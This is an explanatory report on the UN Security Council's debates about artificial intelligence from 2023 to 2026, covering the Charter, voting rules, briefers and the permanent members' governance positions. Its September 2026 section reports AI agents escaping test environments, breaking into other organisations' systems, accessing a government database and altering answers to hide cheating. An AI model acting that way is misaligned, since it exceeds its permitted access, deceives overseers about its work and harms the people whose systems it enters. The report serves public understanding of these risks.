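# The UN Security Council's debates on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

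## The Security Council, the veto and the meetings on AI

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and primary responsibility for international peace and security. It held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023 and met on the subject again in December 2024, September 2025, and September and November 2026. Heads of state, ministers, academic researchers and the heads of AI companies have spoken at these meetings. The member states disagree about whether the Council should discuss AI and about who should govern the technology. The practical effect of their disagreement depends on the Council's powers and its voting rules, under which any one of five members can defeat a resolution.

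Those five, called the permanent five because they always sit on the Council, are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has one vote and none has a veto, elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

### What the Charter lets the Council do

In Article 24 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions, so the Council can bind all UN members, while the General Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security. The Council can hold a discussion without first finding that a danger exists, and all its meetings on AI so far have been discussions.

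Chapter VI of the Charter deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to friction between states, to establish whether it is likely to endanger peace. The Council's other powers under this chapter are mostly to make recommendations. Chapter VII gives it the power to coerce. Under Article 39, the Council must first find that a state has committed aggression, or that there is a breach of the peace or a threat to it. It may then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as economic sanctions or the interruption of communications. If it considers those inadequate, it may authorise military action under Article 42.

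The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the decision that such a threat exists as more political than legal, and notes that the Council has identified threats well beyond armed conflict. In 2014 the Council found the Ebola outbreak in West Africa to be a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it was more guarded about COVID-19, which it called "likely to endanger" the maintenance of peace. That wording comes from Chapter VI, under which the Council cannot impose sanctions or authorise force.

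### How the Council votes

Each member has one vote, and under Article 27 the rule for procedural decisions differs from the rule for everything else.

A procedural decision is one about how the Council works, such as adopting an agenda, inviting a speaker or suspending a meeting. It needs votes in favour from any nine members, and no state can veto it. On 31 January 2022, for example, Russia forced a vote on whether to hold a meeting about its troops near Ukraine. The meeting went ahead with ten votes in favour, although Russia and China voted against and three members abstained.

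On any other matter, including a finding under Article 39, a draft needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, which is known as a veto. A draft with fourteen votes in favour fails if China casts the only vote against. If all five permanent members abstain, a draft can still pass with the votes of nine elected members. Elected members have no veto, but seven of them can block a draft by withholding their votes.

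The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. Read literally, this means an abstention by any of them would block a decision. Since its early years, however, the Council has not treated abstentions as vetoes, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. A permanent member can therefore let a text it dislikes pass without endorsing it. Article 27 also requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain on decisions under Chapter VI, but not on those under Chapter VII. The Council has seldom enforced this requirement.

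States could in principle dispute which rule applies. In June 1945 the powers that sponsored the Charter declared that the veto would cover the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural, but in the same declaration they accepted that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a situation. A permanent member that thinks AI is outside the Council's remit can object, complain in its speech or vote against the agenda, but it can keep the subject out only if at least six other members also withhold their votes.

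### What a presidency can do alone

The presidency of the Council passes to a new member every month in English alphabetical order. In practice, the member holding it proposes one or two subjects of its own (diplomats call these "signature events"), picks the format, suggests outside speakers and can have its own minister or head of state chair the meeting. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026) announced the country's first presidency, with Ukraine and new technologies as its priorities, and a debate on technology followed.

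This discretion has mattered more than usual for AI. According to Security Council Report's 2026 study, the Council has no dedicated agenda item on emerging technologies and no regular reporting on them, so the subject comes up when a member decides to raise it. The meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 all took place under the catch-all item "Maintenance of international peace and security". News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026) shows that the November 2026 meeting did too.

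A presidency also writes the concept note, which sets out a meeting's purpose and the questions for it. The first three presidencies to take up AI framed the Council's role differently. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the United Kingdom asked how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk that AI would worsen conflicts. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four American questions, which are about what "the international community" and "member states" should do and do not mention the Council. The Republic of Korea (South Korea) went furthest, asking how the Council could address the most immediate risks of misuse "through its tools and mandates", according to the summary of its note in Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

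The presidency cannot decide for the other members. Even the list of speakers needs the Council's consent, which members normally give by staying silent. In the United Nations transcript of the September 2025 debate, the chair proposes that the Council invite the listed speakers and then says, "There being no objection, it is so decided."

### Meetings and texts

At a briefing, invited speakers inform the Council and its fifteen members respond. At an open debate, UN members outside the Council may also speak, so the meetings are long. The 2025 debate on AI began on 24 September and resumed on the next two days. The recording of the 25 September session, in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), runs for just over three hours. The Korean presidency had first planned a briefing, which Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)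 announced that August. A meeting is called "high-level" when ministers or heads of state attend, but this gives it no additional powers.

Arria-formula meetings are named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992. Council members convene them informally, with no official record and no power to take decisions. Members can use them to hear experts on subjects that are too contentious or too new for the Council chamber. Security Council Report counts 23 technology meetings from late 2016 to 2025. Nearly two thirds were Arria-formula meetings, partly because cyber security was politically sensitive.

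The Council's texts differ more sharply than its meetings do. A resolution goes to a vote under Article 27 and can bind states. A presidential statement is issued in the Council's name without a vote, but all fifteen members must agree to it, so any member, elected or permanent, can block it. A press statement also needs the agreement of all fifteen, but it goes to the media and does not become an official Council document. States can also publish joint statements at any time, which represent only the states that join them.

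### The formal meetings

| Date and title | Meeting number | Chair | Format | Briefers | Text adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023, "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security" | 9381 | James Cleverly, Foreign Secretary, United Kingdom | High-level briefing | António Guterres, UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, Anthropic; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None |
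| 19 December 2024, on artificial intelligence | 9821 | Antony Blinken, Secretary of State, United States | High-level briefing | Guterres; Yann LeCun, Meta; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University | None |
| 24 September 2025, resumed 25 and 26 September, "Artificial intelligence and international peace and security" | 10005 | Lee Jae Myung, President, Republic of Korea | High-level open debate | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal; Yejin Choi, Stanford University | None |
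| 23 September 2026, "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" | – | Jean-Noël Barrot, Foreign Minister, France | Ministerial-level briefing | Bengio, for the UN's scientific panel on AI; Sam Altman, OpenAI; Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | None reported |
| 24 November 2026, "Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change" | – | Edgars Rinkēvičs, President, Latvia | High-level open debate | Guterres (the only one named in press coverage) | None reported |

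Press coverage of the two 2026 meetings gives no meeting numbers, hence the dashes.

The September 2026 meeting had the narrowest subject of the five. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It was also the first meeting at which most of the briefers, three out of four, were company executives.

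All three came from companies based in the United States. The press had announced that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, would take part, but neither seems to have spoken. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that a French official had listed four briefers on the eve of the meeting, with Amodei and Delangue joining remotely. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and its Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) named the same four afterwards, and the Chinese report also identifies Barrot as the chair. Xinhua is China's state news agency and is very unlikely to have left out a Chinese company that addressed the Security Council. Yi Zeng, who spoke in 2023, therefore remains the only briefer from an institution in China at the meetings for which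 the full list is known.

The November 2026 debate belongs in the series, although AI was only one of its subjects. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a page republished from the UN's news service, describes a debate about how AI, drones and disinformation are changing war and whether conflict resolution can keep up. The debate's English title comes from Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) and matches the Latvian title in Valsts prezidenta kanceleja's *TIEŠRAIDE* (2026), the notice in which the Latvian president's office announced that Rinkēvičs would preside.

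### The informal steps

- **17 May 2021:** China, with Kenya and Mexico, held an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies and peace and security, two years before the first formal meeting on AI.
- **19 December 2023:** Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI's effect on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation.
- **4 April 2025:** Greece, France and the Republic of Korea held one on safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI, with Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands as co-sponsors.
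- **31 December 2025:** Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security.
- **18 November 2026:** an informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security met for the first time.

Slovenia started the joint statement on the last day of its two-year term. France was the only permanent member among the four states that joined it. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, the four recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and pledged to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". They also insisted that any use of AI comply with international law. They took no position on how to govern AI, which the institute interprets as a way to keep the subject open without a fight over jurisdiction.

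The expert group may be the more lasting step, because it does not have to wait for a Council president who is sympathetic to the subject. Security Council Report had recommended a group of this kind in March 2026.

### What the Council has adopted

The Council has apparently adopted no resolution or presidential statement on AI, at these meetings or any other, through November 2026. It has come close to the subject in two ways.

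On 21 October 2024 the Council agreed a presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland, on science, technology and innovation in general. The statement committed the Council to considering scientific advances more systematically, particularly their effect on peace and security. All fifteen members, including Russia and China, accepted that wording. There has been little follow-up. According to Security Council Report, efforts to have the Secretary-General report to the Council on such developments have failed.

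The other text concerned terrorism. On 11 September 2026 the Council marked 25 years since the attacks on the United States. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) of that day, again from UN News, reported that a presidential statement was expected, the first on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks that touched on new language about technology. The next day Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quoted the agreed text, which lists AI with drones, satellites and social media as something terrorists use, but called it a press statement. Reporters easily confuse the two kinds of statement, and the preview and the report cannot both be right. Either way, the text was about terrorists and their tools. Greece's open debate of 29 October 2026 was also on a related subject, emerging technologies and maritime security. Pavļuta-Deslandes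 (2026), in *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate*, thanked the Greek presidency for it on Latvia's behalf.

The accounts of these meetings mention no draft resolution on AI so, as far as they show, no permanent member has yet had the chance to veto one.

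## Whether AI is a threat to peace that the Council may act on

The Council has never had to vote on whether AI falls within its remit, so its members have argued the point in speeches. Most of the arguments appeared at the first meeting, in July 2023, and the fullest source for them is the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). No speaker that day laid out the whole case for the Council's competence, meaning its authority to deal with a subject. Taken together, though, the speeches in favour rest on four premises:

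1. The Council may deal with any danger to international peace, whatever its cause.
2. AI creates dangers of that kind or makes existing ones worse.
3. These dangers cross borders, so no state can deal with them alone.
4. The Council can do something about them that other bodies cannot.

The first premise is the hardest to dispute. Security Council Report describes the Charter as technology-neutral because its rules on peace and security concern effects. The International Court of Justice took the same view in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, holding that the Charter's rules cover any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". The Council has also called an epidemic a threat to the peace, so a member can hardly object that software cannot be one. The objections in 2023 were to the second and fourth premises.

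Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish that AI is a threat to the peace under Article 39, a finding that would allow the Council to impose sanctions or authorize force. In July 2023, speakers debated whether the Council should discuss and monitor AI, and none asked for an Article 39 finding.

### The dangers speakers described in 2023

James Cleverly, speaking for the United Kingdom, gave a modest reason for the meeting: "AI will affect the work of the Council." He said AI could strengthen or upset strategic stability, and that it challenged basic assumptions about defence and deterrence. It could help states and non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, although it could also help stop their spread. It was changing the speed, scale and spread of disinformation, the only one of these dangers he described as a harm already under way.

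UN Secretary-General António Guterres said attackers were already using AI against critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. Of the claims made, this was the closest to the Council's daily work, since the Council sends the peacekeepers, but Guterres gave no examples. He also warned that some AI systems could create security risks by accident.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, traced the danger to two properties of AI systems: their potential for misuse and their unpredictability. Useful abilities come with harmful ones, so a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make a biological weapon. Clark compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. Users discover abilities that nobody planned, and some faults appear only after release. Clark thought the danger was greater because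 so few companies were building the systems.

Clark proposed testing as the remedy. He said there were no agreed standards for checking the most advanced systems for misuse or safety, which left companies knowing more than the governments that had to deal with them. He argued that sensible regulation would start with the ability to measure what a system can do, and that grand policies without such measurements would fail. Clark did not suggest that the Council should do the measuring, but his argument matters for the second premise because members cannot judge whether a system endangers peace without knowing what it can do.

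Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who was giving a personal view, went much further. He told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, but did not say how likely he thought it was. He thought that existing systems had no real understanding, but that AI might still exploit human weaknesses and people had found no protection against this. In the longer term, he said, nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity, and finding one might take decades.

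Among the member states, China came closest to the language of the Charter. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that the misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists "will pose a significant threat to international peace and security", and suggested that the Council study how AI is used in conflicts. A permanent member that is often wary of widening the Council's agenda therefore accepted the second premise for at least one kind of misuse, although it was far from proposing a finding under Article 39.

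### Why states cannot manage alone, and what the Council might add

"AI knows no borders," said Cleverly, and no one disagreed. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, gave three more specific reasons why the technology would be hard to govern:

- The public already has access to powerful models.
- AI tools can move around the world almost without trace, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents.
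- Private companies lead the field to an extent that has few parallels in other strategic technologies.

These are good reasons for states to act together but weaker reasons for the Council to act, because its usual tools, such as embargoes and inspections, work best on goods that inspectors can find and governments that sanctions can hurt.

Guterres's main proposal was for a body outside the Council. He welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI and named three models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. The new entity would run monitoring and governance arrangements that states had agreed on, and would lend expertise to governments that lacked it. So far states have built something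 like the third model, not an inspectorate. In August 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Guterres cited the Charter's concern for "succeeding generations" to justify a UN role. The phrase comes from the preamble and applies to the whole organisation. He wanted the Council to lead work towards common measures for transparency, accountability and oversight.

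Mostly elected members argued for the fourth premise, and they largely wanted the Council to monitor AI. Malta said that the Council had an "important anticipatory role" and should deal with threats as they arose. Switzerland thought the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI actively, while following the General Assembly's lead on the legal framework. Albania saw a role for the Council in assessing risks, and Ecuador said it could not neglect the "robotization" of conflict.

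To help the Council keep watch on AI, Yi Zeng asked it to consider a working group on AI for peace and security. He argued that experts would find it easier to agree and could help members with their decisions. The Council does not appear to have formed one. The closest equivalent is an informal expert group on technology in general, which first met in November 2026, forty months after he spoke.

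### The objections, and how far the replies go

Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy spoke last in July 2023, so nobody in the chamber answered him. He argued that AI was at an early stage and that the unknowns still far outnumbered the knowns. He said the British concept note contained no concrete arguments for an organic link between AI and peace, "at least not yet", and merely listed technological trends that could apply to any field. He thought states should first work out what the risks were, which would probably take years, and said specialised forums had already begun that work.

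Polyanskiy had also asked a chatbot whether AI is a threat to international peace and security, and he read out the answer. According to it, AI "can pose certain threats" but can also have a positive impact. The dangers it listed were more powerful cyberattacks, weapons that use force without direct human involvement, and disinformation. Polyanskiy concluded that AI agreed with Russia that the supposed connection was "somewhat artificial". But the answer suggests that the connection is real, and its list overlaps with Cleverly's. Perhaps Polyanskiy meant to show how easily anyone can produce such a list, which would fit his complaint about the concept note, but he did not say so. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence about the Council's mandate, whichever side it favours.

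The rest of Polyanskiy's speech is also hard to reconcile with his objection. He accused Western governments and technology companies of using AI to spread disinformation and of tolerating hate speech against Russians. He said the main source of threats was AI's "unscrupulous champions" and not AI itself, but most of the other speakers were also worried about people misusing AI. His real disagreement was with the idea of a general link between AI and threats to peace, and he had a point there, since most uses of AI have nothing to do with the Council.

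Security Council Report has since given a better answer to his "not yet" than it got at the time. It argues that the dangers of a new technology may become clear only once it is widely used, when they are harder to contain. This is a good argument for monitoring AI early, but it does not support having the Council declare a threat, because a declaration requires a threat that members can already identify.

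Brazil accepted that the Council could act on a particular incident involving AI, but objected to the Council becoming the main forum for discussing the technology. Brazil's ambassador, França Danese, opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, then argued that AI had developed mostly as a civilian technology and that its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. He thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter and warned the Council not to "overly securitize the topic" by concentrating discussion in its chamber. He considered the General Assembly the best place for a long-term discussion, but wanted the Council to stay vigilant and "ready to respond to any incidents involving the use of AI".

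Ghana's Agyeman said that developing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider membership had an equal stake in the outcome and rules without global consensus would not hold. His objection doesn't apply to the monitoring role that Switzerland proposed, but it counts against more ambitious proposals, such as the one Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, made in September 2025. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, Nawrocki said that the Council could take the lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and could enforce limits on its use against people.

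The United States had in effect replied to all three in advance. Its representative, DeLaurentis, said that the Council already had experience with "dual-use capabilities", those with both civilian and military uses. He said it had succeeded by working with companies and civil society as well as states, both in its own meetings and through other UN bodies. He also wanted members to keep discussing "when and how to take action" against governments or others who misuse AI to undermine peace.

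DeLaurentis gave no examples, but resolution 1540 of 2004 is an obvious one. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required every state to adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution did not target any single country or attack. It is a good answer to Polyanskiy, because it shows that the Council can treat the spread of a dangerous capability as a threat in itself. It is less reassuring for Ghana, because the Council's fifteen members made law for all other states.

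### The briefings of September 2026

When the members met in September 2026, they had actual incidents to discuss as well as forecasts. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments at leading companies and broken into other organisations' computers. On the day of the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that one such agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control.

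France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's competence because it makes cyber, biological and chemical knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain. This argument is stronger than the British one of 2023 because it identifies a mechanism and is close to what the Council did in resolution 1540. But it addresses misuse, and the meeting was also about loss of control, which could cause harm without anyone intending it.

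The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had raised both dangers with the Council a year earlier, along with the concentration of power. His warnings then were mainly forecasts. He said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists did not know how to make it reliably follow instructions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in 2026 he told members agents had already escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed answers to hide their cheating. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect companies of issuing warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

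The three company heads who spoke after him differed on the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both warned of loss of control and of AI in the wrong hands. Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been hit by one of the break-ins, was more worried about unequal access to powerful AI and cautioned against stories built on fear. The requests below come from the accounts by Xinhua and Stanciuc.

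| Briefer | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Licensing of frontier AI (the most capable models); a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks; fast, accurate incident reports; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats |
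| Dario Amodei | Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; means for states to evaluate models and verify commitments; common testing standards and notification of incidents that matter for global security |
| Clément Delangue | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, including compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did; more open-source AI |

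All four wanted better incident reporting, and Altman and Amodei wanted the common standards that Clark had said were missing three years earlier. Most of this is work for regulators or a technical agency like the one Guterres had in mind. Amodei's request for a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons best fits the Council's past practice. The press accounts include no appeal to the Council to declare AI a threat to the peace.

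The briefers also differed on how much depends on governments. Bengio rejected the idea that the companies were trapped in a race and said they could slow down if they chose. Altman said his company had slowed down before and would again. Amodei made a similar promise but insisted that the risks were bigger than any one company. Such promises are hard to rely on. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both firms had released new models within about a week of calling for frontier AI development to be paced.

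The summer's incidents make it much harder to argue that the dangers are hypothetical. It is less clear whether the incidents endanger international peace, because the break-ins grew out of companies' own tests and the accounts describe no resulting armed conflict or quarrel between states. The Council could more easily address them under its power of investigation in Article 34. If an American company's agent entered a foreign government's systems and that government quarrelled with the United States over it, the Council could investigate without first deciding whether AI in general is a threat.

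### Russia's objection in 2025 and 2026

Russia has continued to contest the Council's role. In September 2025, according to Security Council Report, it still questioned how AI as an overarching theme related to the Council's mandate. It had raised much the same objection in 2023, but accepted the presidential statement on science and peace in October 2024.

A year later, Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, put more weight on who sits in the Council. According to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, he argued that Western countries predominate in the Council and would probably try to impose a self-serving approach to AI on everyone else, while Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats to be properly heard. He said that AI-assisted cyberattacks belonged in the General Assembly's new permanent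 forum on cyber security, and military AI in the expert talks in Geneva. But he said Russia did not object in principle to a multilateral dialogue on AI or to studying its effects on international peace and security, provided that the dialogue was inclusive, between states and based on consensus.

This concedes much of the second premise, since there is no reason to study effects on peace that do not exist. The complaint about the Council's membership is only partly fair. In 2026 Western states held six of the fifteen seats (Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States), too few to pass anything alone, and Russia could veto any binding text. But Western states hold three of the five permanent seats, and Western presidencies convened four of the five formal meetings on AI, if one counts Latvia's. Repkin's complaint is therefore more reasonable if it is about who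 sets the agenda.

### Military AI

Military AI is a different case, because few people would deny that weapons concern the Council. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that in the recent fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. He also warned that AI leaves less time for diplomacy. A dispute of that kind between two states is ordinary Council business, whether or not his account is accurate.

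The objection about duplication is strongest here, since states can already negotiate elsewhere. The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The General Assembly has a separate process for military AI more broadly, which led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) called the exchange the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices.

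Guterres has used the Council's meetings to put pressure on these negotiations. In July 2023 he called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control, and for states to agree that people must always keep control of nuclear weapons. He repeated both demands in September 2025, adding that human judgement must govern every use of force. Repkin told the Council that the Geneva experts had agreed a report by consensus in early September 2026, with a working definition of autonomous weapons and parameters for human control. He presented this as proof that the forum was effective.

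Global Issues reported that around 100 countries tried to negotiate a binding treaty in Geneva in November 2026 but failed, leaving Guterres's deadline almost impossible to meet. The following week he told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future". He said its members had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace.

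## Who should govern AI: the positions of the permanent five

On 22 September 2026 Guterres told the General Assembly that humanity must govern AI "before it governs us", as Hendrix reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (2026). A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The two men may disagree less than it seems, because speakers at the Council use "governance" for at least four different things:

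- Shared principles: statements about how people should build and use AI, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. States can adopt them without creating a body or accepting any checks.
- Common testing and incident reporting: agreed ways to measure what a model can do, and to tell others when a system misbehaves.
- A UN coordinating role: the UN as the place where states compare rules, hear from scientists and negotiate. The General Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance are of this kind.
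- Supranational oversight: supervision by a body whose decisions bind states without their case-by-case consent.

From 2023 to 2025, none of the permanent five asked the Security Council for an independent AI regulator. The Council comes closest to supranational oversight, and the five have a veto there that they might not have in such a regulator. At the Council's July 2023 meeting, the calls for binding rules on AI came from elected members. Ecuador wanted a legally binding international framework, and Mozambique wanted a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk.

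Verbatim records exist for the speeches of 2023 and 2024. The fullest source for the September 2025 speeches is an automatic transcript by the United Nations. It records China, Russia and France through their English interpreters, so the exact wording of their speeches in it deserves less weight.

### The United States

DeLaurentis's speech in July 2023 was mostly about principles. He was open to discussing when the Council should act on misuse of AI, and he described a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks and a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights. He asked all states to endorse a political declaration on military AI, under which a human chain of command would have to answer for what the technology does. He said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He did not address the new UN entity that Guterres had proposed earlier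 that morning.

By December 2024 the United States could cite more international work on AI. At that month's meeting, Blinken listed a Group of Seven code of conduct for developers, a General Assembly resolution that passed by consensus, and a treaty on AI and human rights with the European Union and nine other countries (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024). He also described an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Washington had launched the month before so that researchers could work out shared benchmarks for testing AI systems. He said the Council's members should use their "collective power to help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI".

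No American speaker has gone further than that in these meetings, but Blinken's intent is unclear. He did not say which norms he meant, or who would enforce them against whom. He was more likely thinking of misuse by hostile states and groups than of having the Council police AI in general, because he had just asked the other members to condemn malicious uses of AI. He was also speaking a month before his administration left office, when a promise about "eventually" committed it to little.

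Kratsios reversed the American position in September 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* quotes him as saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." He argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation and stifles innovation, and so makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He counted worries about "so-called existential risk" among the obstacles to progress. He accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and be destabilising, but he offered the standards in American law as the safeguards for national security uses.

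This argument is reasonable against a world regulator but much weaker against common testing or incident reporting, which centralise very little. Kratsios also offered an alternative, in which the United States would export complete packages of AI technology so that allies and trade partners could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American products, and American AI would become the "global gold standard". This would also let the United States set rules, since whoever supplies a system decides much of how it behaves.

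In September 2026, Trump's adviser put his position more mildly. He accepted that states would discuss AI "in this forum and in others", but said the talks could not be allowed to drift, according to the mission's text, which the Center on International Cooperation links to. *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, adds that he did not consider the speed of AI's development a reason for international controls. This directly answered the briefers, who had based much of their case on speed.

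That week, Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to ask the UN for it (Roytburg, 2026). The United States also stayed out when twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body (Hallas, 2026). Gold (2026) described the White House as isolated in brushing off AI safety, contrasting Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

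Washington has dropped its support in the Council for forms of governance less demanding than a supranational regulator, above all the idea that members should set norms together and back them. Its refusal of such a regulator is not much of a change, because DeLaurentis and Blinken never proposed one. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which suggests that the Trump administration will still accept incident reporting if it negotiates the terms itself and no international body is in charge.

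### China

Zhang Jun gave the Council five points in July 2023, and China has kept to most of them since:

1. Ethics first. AI should be "for good" and centred on people, but each country may build a governance system that suits its own conditions.
2. Safety and control. States need ways to warn of risks and respond to them, and to test AI over its whole life, so that humanity can "press the pause button at critical moments".
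3. Fairness. Developing countries should have equal access to AI and more say in decisions about it.
4. Openness. States should cooperate across borders and oppose "exclusive clubs".
5. Peaceful use. No country should use AI to seek military dominance or to undermine another's sovereignty.

The pause button is the most striking of these points, but Zhang did not say who would press it. If each government can pause the systems on its own territory, he was describing national regulation with some shared testing, whereas a global pause would need an authority above states. His first point makes the national version much more likely. Immediately after mentioning the button, he said that leading companies should be clear about who is responsible and should avoid developing risky technologies with serious consequences.

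He also complained that "certain developed countries" were seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others. He named no country, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China nine months earlier. China has repeated the complaint at every meeting on AI since. In December 2024 Fu Cong, by then China's ambassador, opposed "small enclaves with high walls" and said that a handful of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. In September 2025 the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and rejected "high fences around a small yard", a phrase that Biden administration officials had used for their own export controls.

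In September 2026, Fu recast the objection to trade restrictions as an argument about peace, which is the Security Council's responsibility. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech, he said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He said that exclusive "small circles" and pressure on states to take sides would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, creating a serious hidden danger to global security. The argument has some merit, because states that cannot test each other's systems or agree on a format for reporting faults will find it harder to deal with an accident. But it also suits China, the country that the restrictions hit hardest, and Fu did not address the American worry that advanced chips and models may strengthen a rival's military.

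China has sounded more willing than any other permanent member to give the UN a leading role in governing AI. Zhang supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN, and Fu has twice called for it to be the main channel for governing AI. Ma went further in 2025, saying, in the interpreters' English, that the Council's own role in advancing global AI governance was "indispensable". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

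China does not oppose oversight, but it has not agreed to undergo it. In its statements, it has committed to helping poorer countries and to taking part in the General Assembly's panel and dialogue, both of which Ma welcomed. It sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on building AI capacity, and Ma promised developing countries 200 training programmes. The statements also make it awkward for China to boycott a UN process that most states support. They do not commit it to letting inspectors into a Chinese laboratory or to obeying a decision that it voted against. Chinese speakers nearly always say that any future framework should rest on "broad consensus", and China can refuse any rule that requires consensus.

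China supports the UN but has also built an institution at home. Ma mentioned China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation in September 2025. A year later Fu announced that it had been set up in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more countries to join. Any state can join, so it is not one of the exclusive clubs that China complains about, but it gives China a second channel besides the main one, the UN.

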